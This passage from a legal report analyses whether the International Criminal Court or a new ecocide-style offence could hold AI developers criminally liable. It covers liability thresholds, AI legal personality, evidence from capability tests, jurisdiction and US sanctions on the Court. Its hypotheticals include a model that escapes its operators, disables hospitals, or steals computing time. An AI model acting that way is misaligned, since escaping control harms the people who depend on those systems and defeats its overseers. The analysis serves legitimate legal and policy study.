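Strict liability would also leave the contextual elements in place. Carpenter's article is about the crime of aggression, which at present only people in control of a state's actions can commit. Even if the mental element were removed, a software engineer would still lack that control, and the blackout case would still not be a war.

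Coco suggests that a lower mental threshold, perhaps including negligence, might be worth considering for those who design or deploy AI without enough caution. This is easier to defend than strict liability, since a negligent person could at least have behaved differently. But people who made a bad mistake would still be labelled war criminals. Recklessness would be a more natural new threshold, because it would cover the board with the 20% estimate but not the engineer who overlooked something.

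### Putting the machine on trial

Swart (2023), in *Constructing “Electronic Liability” for International Crimes*, would amend the Rome Statute to give AI systems a form of legal personality, so that a system could itself be a defendant. The law already treats companies as persons, and New Zealand has given legal personality to a river. The AI system would be strictly liable because it has no guilty mind, and the sanctions would be fines and guarantees that the conduct would not happen again. People who had directed the system could still face trial.

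Swart argues that although punishing a machine cannot give it what it deserves, international trials are also meant to deter crimes, establish the truth and give victims a hearing. In the blackout case, where there would otherwise be no trial, trying the machine might serve some of these purposes.

A model has no money to pay a fine. Swart sees electronic liability as a way to make the unseen manufacturer or programmer pay, so the developer would bear the fine. The court would also have to decide what exactly it was convicting, since a developer may run thousands of copies of a model, replace it within months and delete it at any time. Convicting the company would be simpler, because it has assets, lawyers and decision-makers who can change its conduct. Either reform would require amending Article 25. According to Coco, most scholars want responsibility to stay with the humans behind the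 machine. In 2019, the United Nations group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons also agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of blaming any one official for a decision that many officials shaped. Winter finds the same problem in software, which hundreds or thousands of people may write, in different companies and countries, sometimes years before anyone uses it and for different purposes. Coco adds a "problem of many things", because a model also depends on vast amounts of data that nobody fully knows or controls.

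The Court must find both the necessary knowledge and a sufficient contribution in the same person. In the earlier example of a developer whose testers knew about the danger and whose fraud team knew about the terrorists, neither team would be guilty, because the Rome Statute has no rule like the Malabo Protocol's for combining what they knew.

Blame may then fall on whoever was closest to the harm. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had allegedly been streaming television, but the criminal investigation of Uber ended without charges in March 2019. Eight months later, as *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* recounts, American safety investigators found that failings by both the driver and Uber had contributed to the death.

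Winter proposes fitting autonomous weapons with recorders like those in aircraft and keeping a list of everyone who worked on each system. A court could use these records to establish who did what, but they would provide much less evidence of what those people knew, and most cases against developers would fail for lack of that evidence.

The problem is also smaller for some decisions than for others. Thousands of people may contribute to training a model, but a few executives usually approve its release, and one manager may decide to leave a suspicious account open. Prosecutors would do better to start from such decisions than from the code. They may also find that the person who best understood the danger did not make the decision. For example, a tester may have argued against the release, while the executive who approved it read only a one-page summary. In that case, the tester is a potential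 witness, and the executive may have a real defence.

### What tests and warnings would prove

AI developers keep extensive records of their tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release, their arguments about the results, and their monitoring of some of what customers do. In the pathogen case, these records would be the main evidence, but different documents would prove very different things.

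Suppose that in January the developer's testers report that the model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The report would show that its readers knew what the model could do, but not that they expected anyone to use it that way, let alone that they knew of this group. It might support a national charge of negligent or reckless killing, but under the Rome Statute it would only be background evidence.

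An internal forecast that put the chance of a mass-casualty attack at 20% might be devastating evidence at a manslaughter trial. At the Court, the defence could use the same forecast to show that the board thought an attack unlikely, and so was not nearly certain of one. Public statements also fail to show near-certainty. In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures show awareness of a danger from the technology in general, but not of what a particular release would do.

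The monitoring staff's June report contains the group's messages about which city to infect. It changes the case because it is about identifiable people and what they intend. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the manager read and believed it. If the messages could have come from novelists researching a thriller, the manager might honestly have doubted that the threat was real. But a claim of doubt would be hard to believe after a follow-up call from the monitoring team, or a warning from the Prosecutor's Office of the kind its cyber policy allows.

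Good records can also protect the innocent. If they show that outside experts tried for months to get past the safeguards and failed, the executives had reason to think the model was safe to release. Prosecutors would need to examine the version the attackers used, but Scharf and Bazzy warn that a system may have changed by the time investigators get to it. A developer that keeps old versions, test results and customer logs makes it easier to establish what happened, whether that helps the prosecution or the defence.

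Swart warns that if guilt depends on knowledge, people have a reason to avoid finding out what their systems are doing. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a chief executive who ignores clear information about crimes by employees can be guilty, but the Statute has no similar wording for crimes by customers. A manager who cancelled the monitoring programme in May would never have received the June report, and would be much harder to convict than the one who read it and did nothing.

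## Could the Court reach AI developers in practice?

The Court could probably claim jurisdiction over an American manager who knowingly helped a group start an epidemic in a member state. But a trial would be very unlikely, because the Court would depend on the United States for the arrest and most of the evidence, and the US government is trying to dismantle the Court.

### Territory and nationality

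Under Article 12 of the Rome Statute, the Court normally has jurisdiction only if the crime occurred on a member state's territory or the accused is a national of a member state. The leading AI developers are based in the United States and China, which are not members and are very unlikely to accept the Court's jurisdiction.

Jurisdiction based on nationality depends on the citizenship of the accused, wherever their employer is registered. Suppose a Canadian and an American manager at a San Francisco developer jointly decide to leave a terrorist group's account open. Canada is a member, so the Court has jurisdiction over the Canadian wherever the group's attack happens. It has jurisdiction over the American only if at least part of the crime took place in a member state. AI developers recruit all over the world, so many employ citizens of member states. Some developers, such as Google DeepMind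 in London and Mistral in Paris, also work in member states.

The US government has long objected to the territorial rule. It holds that no international court may try the nationals of a state that has not accepted that court's jurisdiction, as Marc Weller explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026). Weller answers that any state may already try foreigners for atrocities, so states should be able to pool this power and give it to a court. France, for example, can try an American for a murder in Paris without US consent.

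This answer seems right, especially for company staff. The American objection is strongest for soldiers and officials, because trying them can amount to judging their government's policy. A manager at a private company does not usually act for the state, although one whose company supplies the army comes closer.

### The Myanmar and Bangladesh rulings

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Bangladesh is a member of the Court, but Myanmar is not. The Prosecutor asked the judges whether the Court had jurisdiction over the deportation even though the soldiers had used force only in Myanmar.

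In September 2018 the judges held that it could. Deportation, unlike forcible transfer within a country, requires the victims to cross a border, and these victims had crossed into a member state. The judges required only that one element of the crime, or part of it, took place there. They also said the Court has "objective personality", meaning that it exists legally even for states that never joined. Weller calls this argument "somewhat daring" because it compares the Court's creation with that of the United Nations.

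A different panel authorised an investigation in November 2019 and stated the rule more generally. It said that at least part of the conduct that makes up the crime must take place in a member state, and that for some crimes this conduct includes its consequences. Murder, for example, requires the victim's death.

These rulings allow the Court to investigate people who never left a non-member state, but the process has been slow. The Prosecutor first publicly requested a warrant in the Myanmar investigation in November 2024, against the country's military leader, Min Aung Hlaing.

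### A model built in California

Suppose the group in the pathogen case uses a Californian developer's model and spreads the disease in Rotterdam. The attackers have killed people on Dutch territory, so the Court has jurisdiction over them without relying on the Myanmar rulings. The same would be true if they attacked Lagos, because Nigeria is also a member.

The developer's manager, who knew about the plan and left the account open, is a harder case. Article 12 refers to the state where "the conduct in question" occurred. The defence would argue that the manager's only conduct was a decision in California. Prosecutors would reply that the conduct in question is the whole crime, including the deaths in Rotterdam.

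The prosecution has the better argument, because an accomplice is charged with a share in someone else's crime, and many national courts treat that share as committed where the main crime took place. But the Court does not appear to have tried anyone who helped commit a crime from a non-member state without leaving it, so the question is unsettled.

The link is weaker if the harm in the member state is not part of the crime. If the group attacked Mumbai instead, a fall in European stock markets would not by itself give the Court territorial jurisdiction, since India is not a member and financial losses are not an element of murder. If the disease spread to Lisbon and killed people there, prosecutors could argue that part of the crime took place in Portugal. They would still have to prove that the accused had the necessary intent or knowledge about such deaths.

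The group's messages to the model might also pass through a data centre in Ireland, a member state, which raises the question of whether that would give the Court jurisdiction. Kenneth Chan Yoon Onn, whose criticism of the draft cyber policy Urs summarises, cautioned against an expansive approach to territory in cyber cases. That caution makes sense here, because if using any server in a member state were enough, the Court could claim jurisdiction over a large share of the crimes that people plan online.

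Jurisdiction over a member's territory does not help in the blackout case, because prosecutors have no crime to charge.

### The Security Council

The Court's territory and nationality requirements don't apply if the United Nations Security Council refers a situation to it. The Council could in theory refer an attack that Americans planned and carried out entirely in the United States.

A referral needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members: the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain. In 2014, 13 members voted to refer the war in Syria, but Russia and China vetoed it. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, can therefore each protect their own developers alone. Both might accept a referral aimed at a terrorist group that had attacked them, but they are very unlikely to accept one that exposed their own executives.

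### If American or Chinese prosecutors act first

Complementarity also protects non-member states, because the Statute's rule applies to any state with jurisdiction over the case. If federal prosecutors in California opened a genuine criminal investigation of the manager over the open account, the Court would have to leave the case to them.

They could use a different name for the crime than the Court does. In 2013 the Court's judges left the case of Abdullah al-Senussi, Libya's former intelligence chief, to the Libyan courts, although Libya was prosecuting him for ordinary crimes. A murder or terrorism charge against the manager could therefore be enough if it covered substantially the same conduct.

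A national investigation would not block the Court if it dealt with a different suspect or different conduct. If American prosecutors charged only the company, or charged the manager only with misleading investors about safety, the Court could still take up the decision about the account. A civil penalty under California's SB 53 would not block the Court either.

In China, the main question might be whether any proceedings against an executive were genuine. The Court's judges can examine whether a state is shielding the suspect, delaying without good reason or running a trial that is not independent. But if a Chinese court acquitted an executive after a short, closed trial, the ICC's judges would have little evidence of how the trial was conducted.

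If a government does nothing, the Court can take the case. A government that wants to keep its country's executives from being tried in The Hague therefore has a reason to investigate them itself, and this may be the most useful pressure the Court could apply. The pressure is weak, though, if the government expects the Court never to get custody of the suspect.

### Arrests and evidence

The Court cannot hold a trial unless the accused is present, and its member states must arrest suspects on its behalf. The United States, which is not a member, has no such duty. A 2002 US law forbids American authorities from handing US citizens over to the Court and largely bars the Court's investigators from working in the country.

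The United States has also signed agreements with about 100 countries, including some members of the Court, that promise not to surrender Americans to the Court without US consent. If the manager went on holiday to one of these members, its government would face conflicting demands. The European Union has argued that the Statute allows such agreements only for people whom a government has sent abroad. On that reading, the agreements would protect a soldier or diplomat but not the manager.

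Obtaining evidence is nearly as difficult. Investigators in Rotterdam could seize the attackers' phones and computers and might recover their conversations with the model. These would show what help the group got, but not whether the manager had read the monitoring team's report. The emails that could prove that would probably be on the developer's servers.

The Court can ask a developer for its records but cannot force an American company to hand them over. In 2021 a US judge refused to order Facebook to give The Gambia posts and messages connected with the persecution of the Rohingya, holding that a federal privacy law protected them. The Gambia wanted them for its genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice. Records would be easier to get from a developer with an office in Dublin or Amsterdam, since a member state could order that office to produce them, but the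 company might argue that only its American headquarters controlled them.

Investigators may also struggle to find out who did what. Pircher (2025), in *The OTP's Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes*, points out that it can be hard to identify the device behind a cyber operation, let alone the person using it. A developer's internal records would often identify that person, which makes its cooperation more important. Under the operational criteria of the 2016 policy paper, the Prosecutor would probably give low priority to a case with no suspect within reach and little prospect of cooperation.

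### American sanctions

The obstacles have become much worse since February 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order that allowed sanctions on the Court's officials. The United States has since imposed them on more than a dozen people. It objects mainly to the arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister over the war in Gaza, and to the investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan. OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that runs the sanctions, added the Court's president, Tomoko Akane, to the sanctions list in August.

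In July 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, began a campaign to dismantle the Court "brick by brick", as quoted in the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Wave of Withdrawals and New US Campaign Threaten Victims' Access to Justice* (2026). On 9 October the US Treasury sanctioned the Court itself, blocking its assets under American control and banning Americans from most dealings with it. Rubio said Trump would "never allow the International Criminal Court to prosecute Americans", according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026).

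The Treasury allowed some exceptions, including a 180-day licence for transactions needed to keep the Court running, which lasts until early April 2027. The State Department said this would give member states time to make progress on American concerns, but it is unclear what will happen after that.

Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Denmark and the Netherlands rejected the sanctions in a joint statement but acknowledged that the sanctions could seriously hinder the Court's work, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Trump ellen fordultak a G7 országok* (2026). Sanctions and visa restrictions would also have kept some participants away from the member states' annual meeting in New York, so the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) announced that the meeting would move to The Hague.

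The ban on dealings could damage a case against an AI developer as much as the lack of money. Many experts in testing advanced models are American or work for American companies. They might first have to ask a sanctions lawyer whether they could legally explain a model's test results to the Court's prosecutors.

### Countries leaving the Court

Seven countries have announced their withdrawal from the Court since June 2026. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger were the first to do so, followed by Venezuela and Chad. Nauru (Naoero in its own language) followed in September, according to Reuters' *Only Naoero heeds Trump's call to abandon ICC* (2026), and Tajikistan in November, according to Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026).

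American pressure explains only some of these departures. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026) reports that an American official asked Chad by phone on 23 July to reconsider its membership, and that Chad acted four days later. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger had agreed to leave nine months before they did, calling the Court a tool of neocolonial repression, according to Benin Web TV's *Niger formalizes its withdrawal from the International Criminal Court*. Venezuela had its own motive, because the Court was investigating its crackdowns on protesters.

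The Court still has 125 members, because withdrawals take a year to take effect. If all seven countries leave and no others join, it will have 118. Hungary had also decided to leave but changed its mind. Human Rights Watch's *EU Should Build on Hungary's Recommitment to ICC* (2026) welcomed the reversal as an opportunity for the whole European Union.

None of the seven is home to a leading AI developer, so their departure barely affects the Court's jurisdiction based on nationality, but it does shrink the territory where victims are protected. Chad's withdrawal takes effect on 27 July 2027, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). If a group used a model to kill thousands of people in Chad after that date, the Court could normally try only suspects who were nationals of a remaining member.

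The Court can still prosecute crimes committed while a country was a member after that country leaves. It stated, in *Venezuela to withdraw from International Criminal Court*, that a departing country keeps the obligations it acquired as a member. The Philippines left in 2019, but in March 2025 its police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to The Hague over killings committed while it was a member.

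### The Court's technology suppliers

The Court stores much of its evidence digitally and has relied heavily on American software, especially Microsoft's. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, then the Court's prosecutor, in February 2025, he lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the Court as a whole. Pircher warned a few months later that the sanctions were already putting prosecutors' access to their digital evidence platforms at risk.

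In September 2026 Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) reported that Microsoft had stopped cooperating with the Court. The evidence is weak, because the report relied on a Russian news agency's account of remarks by one defence lawyer. The October sanctions do not require Microsoft to do this, since one of the licences listed in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026) covers telecommunications and enterprise software for the Court. But the Treasury can withdraw a licence, so the Court's computers now depend partly on continued permission from a government that wants to close it.

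The Court has been moving away from American products. The *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (ICC Assembly of States Parties, June 2026) covers a project called Operation Tech Autonomy. European suppliers may not be a complete solution, however. The Dutch cloud company ProcoliX gave up its contracts with the Court for fear of American sanctions, according to the Russian trade publication CNews (*Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом*, 2026).

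An investigation of an AI developer would also create a conflict of interest. Pircher worries that the technology companies helping prosecutors may also be supplying the armies under investigation. Some of the largest cloud providers also build AI models or invest in the companies that do, so prosecutors could end up storing evidence against a developer on its main investor's servers.

### Warrants without a trial

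Supporters of the Court can reply that a warrant has consequences even if no trial follows. The judges issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023, and he stayed away from a summit in South Africa that August because South Africa, as a member of the Court, would have had a duty to arrest him. Mongolia, also a member, welcomed him the following year instead of arresting him, but a wanted person still has to consider the risk of arrest before every trip.

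A warrant could affect a technology executive more than a president, because presidents travel with diplomatic protection and other governments have strong reasons not to arrest them. An executive wanted by the Court could not safely visit London, Paris, Tokyo or Toronto, where an AI developer may have offices, customers and investors. Banks and business partners might avoid the executive, and the board might prefer a chief executive who could attend meetings abroad. Warrants also do not expire, and the Duterte case shows how quickly a suspect can lose protection when politics at home change.

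But a warrant requires reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed one of the Court's crimes, so the judges might issue one for the manager but not for a merely careless board. A warrant that never leads to a trial is also poor justice, because the suspect suffers some of the punishment and the victims never hear the evidence. The US government would almost certainly retaliate, so a member state deciding whether to arrest an American executive would have to weigh its duty to the Court against the risk of sanctions on its own banks and officials.

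## Would a crime modelled on ecocide reach AI developers?

A crime modelled on ecocide could reach AI executives who knowingly put other people's lives at grave risk. The Court's present crimes almost never cover such conduct. Prosecutors would not have to prove that there was a war or an attack on civilians, or even that the disaster happened. But they would have to prove that the executives knew how serious the risk was. Countries could also exempt their own nationals by not accepting the new crime.

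### The 2021 definition

The American biologist Arthur Galston popularised the word "ecocide" in 1970, when he condemned the US military's use of the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam. *A Tale of Two Definitions* (Opinio Juris, 2023) recounts that his own research had helped others to develop the herbicide. In the 1990s the UN's International Law Commission considered including severe environmental damage in a draft code of international crimes, but its chairman removed the provision without a recorded reason. In *Ecocide Before the International Criminal Court*, Palarczyk (2023) thinks the nuclear lobby and a few states probably pressed for the removal.

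The Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaign group, brought together 12 lawyers in late 2020 to draft the definition now under discussion. Richard Rogers, the lawyer behind the Cambodian complaint, was one of the panel's deputy chairs. The foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021) sets out the definition, which would make ecocide the fifth crime in the Rome Statute. People would commit ecocide through "unlawful or wanton acts" if they knew of a "substantial likelihood" that the acts would cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. The panel defined the main terms as follows.

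- Severe damage involves very serious harm to any part of the environment, including grave effects on human life or on natural, cultural or economic resources.
- Widespread damage extends beyond a limited area, crosses a border, or affects an entire ecosystem, an entire species or a large number of people.
- Long-term damage is irreversible, or nature cannot repair it within a reasonable time.
- Wanton acts show reckless disregard for damage that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits.

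The panel borrowed much of this from the war crime of excessive environmental damage, but made the test easier to meet. The war crime requires damage that is severe, widespread and long-term, whereas ecocide requires severity and only one of the other two. Ecocide can also be committed in peacetime. In *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question*, a debate that the website ICC Forum published in May 2026, Killean supports the new crime partly because it would treat the destruction of nature as a wrong in itself, without requiring an attack on people.

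The panel also lowered the mental element. It thought the near certainty that judges require under Article 30 was too narrow for environmental damage, so it chose a form of recklessness instead. A mining executive who knew that a waste dam would probably fail, and kept using it to save money, could be guilty without being nearly certain that it would fail.

That executive could be guilty even if the dam held. Ecocide is a crime of endangerment, so guilt depends on knowingly creating the danger, whether or not harm follows. Drunk driving is similar, since a driver can be guilty without causing a crash.

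### The amendment and national laws

Vanuatu, supported by Fiji and Samoa, proposed the panel's text as an amendment, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo later joined them. According to the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024), Vanuatu presented the amendment to the group in September 2024 and followed it with draft Elements of Crimes in November.

Progress since then has been slow. Jojo Mehta of Stop Ecocide International told The Brussels Times that the group concentrated on the crime of aggression in 2025. That July, the Assembly of States Parties set up a subgroup on aggression and scheduled another meeting on the crime for 2027. In the ICC Forum debate, the lawyer Christopher Lentz described the ecocide amendment as still under consideration in May 2026. The member states do not appear to have voted on it since.

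Adoption would need a two-thirds majority if the members could not reach a consensus. The best indication of support is an October 2025 vote at the International Union for Conservation of Nature, a body of governments and conservation groups, on a resolution endorsing the proposed crime. Mehta said that 46 states took part and only a handful objected, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Oman and Norway, all oil producers. But such a resolution does not expose anyone to prosecution.

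Even a successful vote might change little. Opinio Juris' *Skeptical Thoughts on the Proposed Crime of “Ecocide” (That Isn’t)* (2021) calls the exercise largely symbolic, because such an amendment applies only to states that accept it, and the most likely offenders would refuse. Ratification of earlier amendments supports this. By November 2024, 46 members had ratified the 2010 aggression amendments, and only 22 had ratified the 2017 ban on biological weapons.

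The same rule would be a serious problem for an AI crime. When the members added new war crimes in 2010, they recorded their understanding that states outside the treaty would have the same protection as members that had not accepted those crimes. If they did the same for an AI crime, the Court could not try an American or Chinese executive for it, even over deaths in a country that had accepted the new crime.

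National parliaments have moved faster. Vietnam has had an ecocide offence for decades, as have Russia and several other former Soviet states. *Gaps in International Criminal Law on Third-Party Responsibility for AI-Enabled Drones* (Kishwar, Gupta and Jindal, 2026) describes Ukraine's version, which covers mass destruction of plants or animals, poisoning of air or water, and other acts that could cause an environmental disaster. France created an ecocide offence in 2021. Chile and Belgium have also created one, according to Promise Institute Europe's *Back to Business* (2025). Belgium's law took effect on 1 September 2026, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News*. Two weeks later, Croatia's government sent its own ecocide proposal to parliament.

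Belgian courts can imprison individuals and fine companies for ecocide, but the offence covers only matters under federal control, such as the North Sea and nuclear waste. Having such a law is also weak evidence of how a government behaves, as Russia's has been in force since the 1990s.

The Rome Statute does not expressly require member states to copy its crimes into national law, so the ICC Bar Association (2025) goes too far in arguing that an ecocide amendment would oblige them to create a matching offence. But a state that accepted the amendment would have a good reason to create one, since it could then keep cases against its own citizens out of the ICC. In AI cases, the Court is so unlikely to get custody of anyone that matching national offences might matter more than the international one.

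### Could ecocide itself cover an AI disaster?

The panel's text could already apply to some uses of AI. If a group used a model to create a crop disease that destroyed harvests across several countries, the environmental damage could be severe and widespread. A manager at the developer who knew of the plan and left the group's account open might be an accomplice to ecocide.

The pathogen case, in which a private group starts an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, is less clear. Prosecutors could argue that the panel's definition of the environment includes the biosphere, of which humans are part, and that its definition of severe damage expressly includes grave effects on human life. The defence would reply that these effects measure how serious damage to nature is, and that an epidemic confined to people does not damage nature. The defence's reading is more natural. Creating a separate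 offence would be a better way to criminalise reckless AI development than interpreting this one broadly.

### An AI offence on the same pattern

The following text is an illustration, made up to test the idea.

> A person commits reckless AI endangerment by unlawful or wanton acts in developing, releasing or operating an AI system, knowing there is a substantial likelihood of mass casualties.

"Mass casualties" here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident, the threshold used in California's SB 53. "Wanton" means what it does in the panel's definition, except that casualties replace environmental damage.

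In the targeting case, officers who knowingly bomb civilians listed by a model are already guilty of a war crime. The new offence would matter for the developer's executives, who might be guilty without knowing about any particular strike if they sold the model after tests showed that it could barely tell civilians from fighters. But the text is too broad for war, because every missile maker knows that its products are likely to kill more than 50 people. The drafters would have to exclude casualties that the laws of war permit.

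The outcome changes most in the pathogen case. Three boards estimated the chance of such an attack at 1%, 20% and 95%, and only the board that estimated 95% came near the standard in Article 30. That board would clearly meet the new mental element, and the board that estimated 20% might. The panel gave no figure for a "substantial likelihood". Its commentary also mentions conduct with a "high likelihood" of causing damage, and a defence lawyer would say that 20% is not high. The prosecution could answer that nobody would call a one-in-five chance of a plane crash insubstantial.

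The board that estimated a 1% chance would probably not be liable. In 2004 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges used the phrase "substantial likelihood" for commanders who give orders, and held that awareness of just any risk, however low, was not enough. Yet a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths means 1,000 deaths on average. A better text for AI might require a lower likelihood when the possible death toll is higher, although that would make the offence harder to define.

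The members of any board that met the standard for liability would be guilty on the day of release. If the board that estimated a 20% chance of an attack was right, there would be an 80% chance of no attack, but its members would still have committed the crime. Prosecutors could therefore act on a whistleblower's documents before anyone died.

The defence would also argue that the terrorists would cause the casualties, not the release. Under the panel's wording, the accused's own acts must be likely to cause the damage, which fits polluters better than suppliers. SB 53 avoids this problem because its test is whether the model would materially contribute to the harm, and an international offence could use the same test.

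In the blackout case, where a model escapes its operators and disables hospitals, executives could be guilty of the new offence if their testers had warned them that the model would probably escape and attack systems that keep people alive. If the testers had predicted only that it might escape and steal computing time, the executives would not have known that mass casualties were likely. If nobody had foreseen the escape, there would still be no crime.

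### When is releasing a model unlawful?

Because international environmental law contains few absolute bans, the panel relied on national law to determine which acts are unlawful. Vanuatu's draft Elements likewise refer to "applicable national or international law". This approach works reasonably well for dumping toxic waste, which most countries prohibit in some form.

Developers of advanced AI have far fewer rules to break. If a large developer skipped a test promised in its SB 53 safety framework and released a model knowing it was likely to cause mass casualties, the release might be unlawful in California, but a developer that had never promised the test could release the same model lawfully. Since developers write these frameworks themselves, the new offence would give them a reason to promise as little as possible.

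A model released online is also available in dozens of countries, and the Elements do not specify which country's law applies. Vanuatu suggests that the members could allow a defence for someone who took proper care and reasonably relied on an official body that turned out to lack authority. An AI developer that followed the advice of a government testing institute would want similar protection.

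### Weighing benefits against deaths

Where no law forbids the release, prosecutors would have to prove that it was wanton. The panel included this test because projects such as housing and transport links can cause severe damage and still be worth building. Critics of the test include Stavros Pantazopoulos, who pointed out in the ICC Forum debate that it could let defendants use economic development to avoid conviction.

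An AI developer could defend itself by claiming very large expected benefits. Suppose the board that saw a 20% chance of 100,000 deaths, or 20,000 expected deaths, also expected the model to speed up medical research and save 50,000 lives. Its lawyers would say the deaths were not clearly excessive compared with that benefit.

Vanuatu's commentary suggests a better comparison. It excludes from the crime activities that are lawful, socially useful, responsibly run and less harmful than the available alternatives. This board could have released the model a few months later with safeguards and kept most of the medical benefit. Hurrying mainly gained it a lead over a rival, which would be a very poor reason to risk 100,000 lives.

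Killean would replace "clearly excessive" with a less demanding standard, such as "unjustified risk", and would consider banning some kinds of harm whatever the benefit. Darryl Robinson defends some form of balancing because people cannot live without affecting the environment, and even heavy damage may sometimes be the least bad choice. His argument is persuasive for the environment but weaker for AI. Farming and building always damage some habitat, whereas outside war very few legitimate activities carry a known, substantial likelihood of killing more than 50 people in one incident. An AI offence could therefore drop the balancing test, or keep it only for emergencies, such as releasing a model to fight an epidemic that is already killing thousands.

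### A clear enough crime

The legality principle requires the law to define a crime clearly before anyone can be punished for it. Article 22 of the Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret definitions strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Article 7 lists the acts that count as crimes against humanity, and Opinio Juris criticised the panel for not doing the same for ecocide.

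A list of prohibited acts gives better warning than a general definition but can miss new kinds of harm. Killean proposes combining a general definition with examples and a residual category for unforeseen harms. An AI offence could use the same structure. Its examples might include releasing a model without safeguards after tests show that it gives expert help with biological weapons, or connecting a model known to evade control to a hospital network. These examples would quickly become outdated, and the Rome Statute is extremely slow to change, so prosecutors would soon have to rely mainly on the residual category. That would bring back the vagueness of a general definition.

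### Proving the odds of something new

Vanuatu's draft Elements require prosecutors to prove both that the acts were substantially likely to cause the damage and that the accused knew this. Engineers can estimate that likelihood for an oil well or a waste dam from decades of accidents, but nobody has comparable records of epidemics started with an AI model or of models that escape and shut down hospitals.

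The defence could call a respected expert who puts the risk at 0.1%, and the prosecution another who puts it at 20%. Judges who could not choose between them would have to acquit. An attack would not settle which estimate was right, because unlikely things sometimes happen, and without an attack the whole trial would be about a forecast.

Branch and Minkova, in *Ecocide, the Anthropocene, and the International Criminal Court*, add that countries have no common standard for acceptable risk and disagree, for example, about how to compare a likely small harm with an unlikely enormous one. A national court can apply its own country's standard, but the ICC would have to invent one. The problem is even greater for AI than for pollution, because the debate about AI largely concerns unlikely, enormous harms.

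Branch and Minkova also argue that the panel's mental element may be too low for some judges and too high to protect the environment. Judges who worry about branding people as international criminals for taking risks could read it narrowly. A company could escape liability by saying it believed its project was green. An AI executive could similarly claim to have trusted the company's safeguards, and that belief would be a complete defence if it was honest, even if it was foolish.

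Vanuatu's commentary closes part of this gap by saying that "recklessly disregarded" includes people who made themselves ignorant through indifference to their duties. But that phrase concerns whether the damage was excessive. The accused must still have known that the damage was substantially likely, so an executive who cancelled the tests before they showed this could escape liability.

### Who could stand trial?

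Neither the panel nor Vanuatu proposed changing Article 25, so the Court would still be unable to try a company for ecocide. It could not try a company for the AI offence either, so prosecutors could not combine what a developer's testers and its fraud team separately knew to prove what the company knew.

Killean warns that trying one executive may even restore the company's reputation, by presenting the crime as the work of one bad person. This seems a real danger for AI, since a developer could dismiss its chief executive and keep selling the same model. Extending the crime to companies would require amending Article 25, which would be much harder.

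### Proposals for an international AI crime

In 2017, the political philosopher Catriona McKinnon proposed a broader crime of endangerment called "postericide". It would cover intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. It could apply to a developer that recklessly built a system capable of causing near extinction, but not to the three hypothetical cases, because their death tolls are far too small.

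Kishwar and colleagues deal with AI more directly, arguing that autonomous drones could destroy wetlands, forests or water supplies while responsibility is spread among designers, programmers, contractors and commanders. They want ecocide recognised as an international crime and liability rules updated to cover private actors who design, deploy or profit from such systems. But they focus on environmental damage in war and do not draft an offence of reckless AI development. Their proposal would help in a case like the targeting one if the strikes had poisoned a river, but not in the blackout case.

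### Criticism of ecocide

Some lawyers object more to giving the Court extra work than to the definition of ecocide. Lentz would add the crime only if the member states also supplied the money and cooperation to enforce it. By December 2025, those states had failed to carry out publicly known arrest warrants or surrender requests for 33 people, and their 2026 budget for the Court was just under €197 million. An AI case would also involve expensive technical evidence, and the defendant would have excellent lawyers.

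Daniel Odonkor, a Ghanaian lawyer, accepts that the Court is a compromised institution but thinks a new treaty or tribunal would take even longer to build. He objects mainly to the definition of ecocide. More than 1.1 million people in Ghana work in illegal mining, which has polluted most of the country's water, and many have no other way to earn a living. Odonkor fears that they would be the most obvious defendants while the investors behind them went unnoticed. The panel answers that its thresholds confine the crime to people with significant culpability for grave damage. The Court's existing rules on accomplices could also reach investors who knowingly finance the mining.

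For AI, the same worry would apply to a hobbyist who adapts a freely available model, while the company that released it has better lawyers and a longer record of apparent caution. An offence could address this by applying only to people with authority over the release of the most powerful models.

Others would not amend the Statute. Palarczyk argues that the Court was built to protect people and cannot easily absorb environmental law, so prosecutors should make fuller use of its existing crimes. Another proposal, which Rohini Mehta examined in November 2026, would list environmental destruction as a crime against humanity in the convention states are now negotiating. Lentz counted 59 states open to some addition of this kind. National courts would try most of these cases, which would reduce the burden on the Court, but prosecutors would still have to prove a widespread or systematic attack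 on civilians.

These more modest approaches make sense for pollution, which can be used to drive people from their land. They offer little for AI accidents such as the blackout, because even with more acts on the list, a crime against humanity would still require an attack on civilians, and these accidents involve none.

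## What are national prosecutors and lawmakers doing about AI developers?

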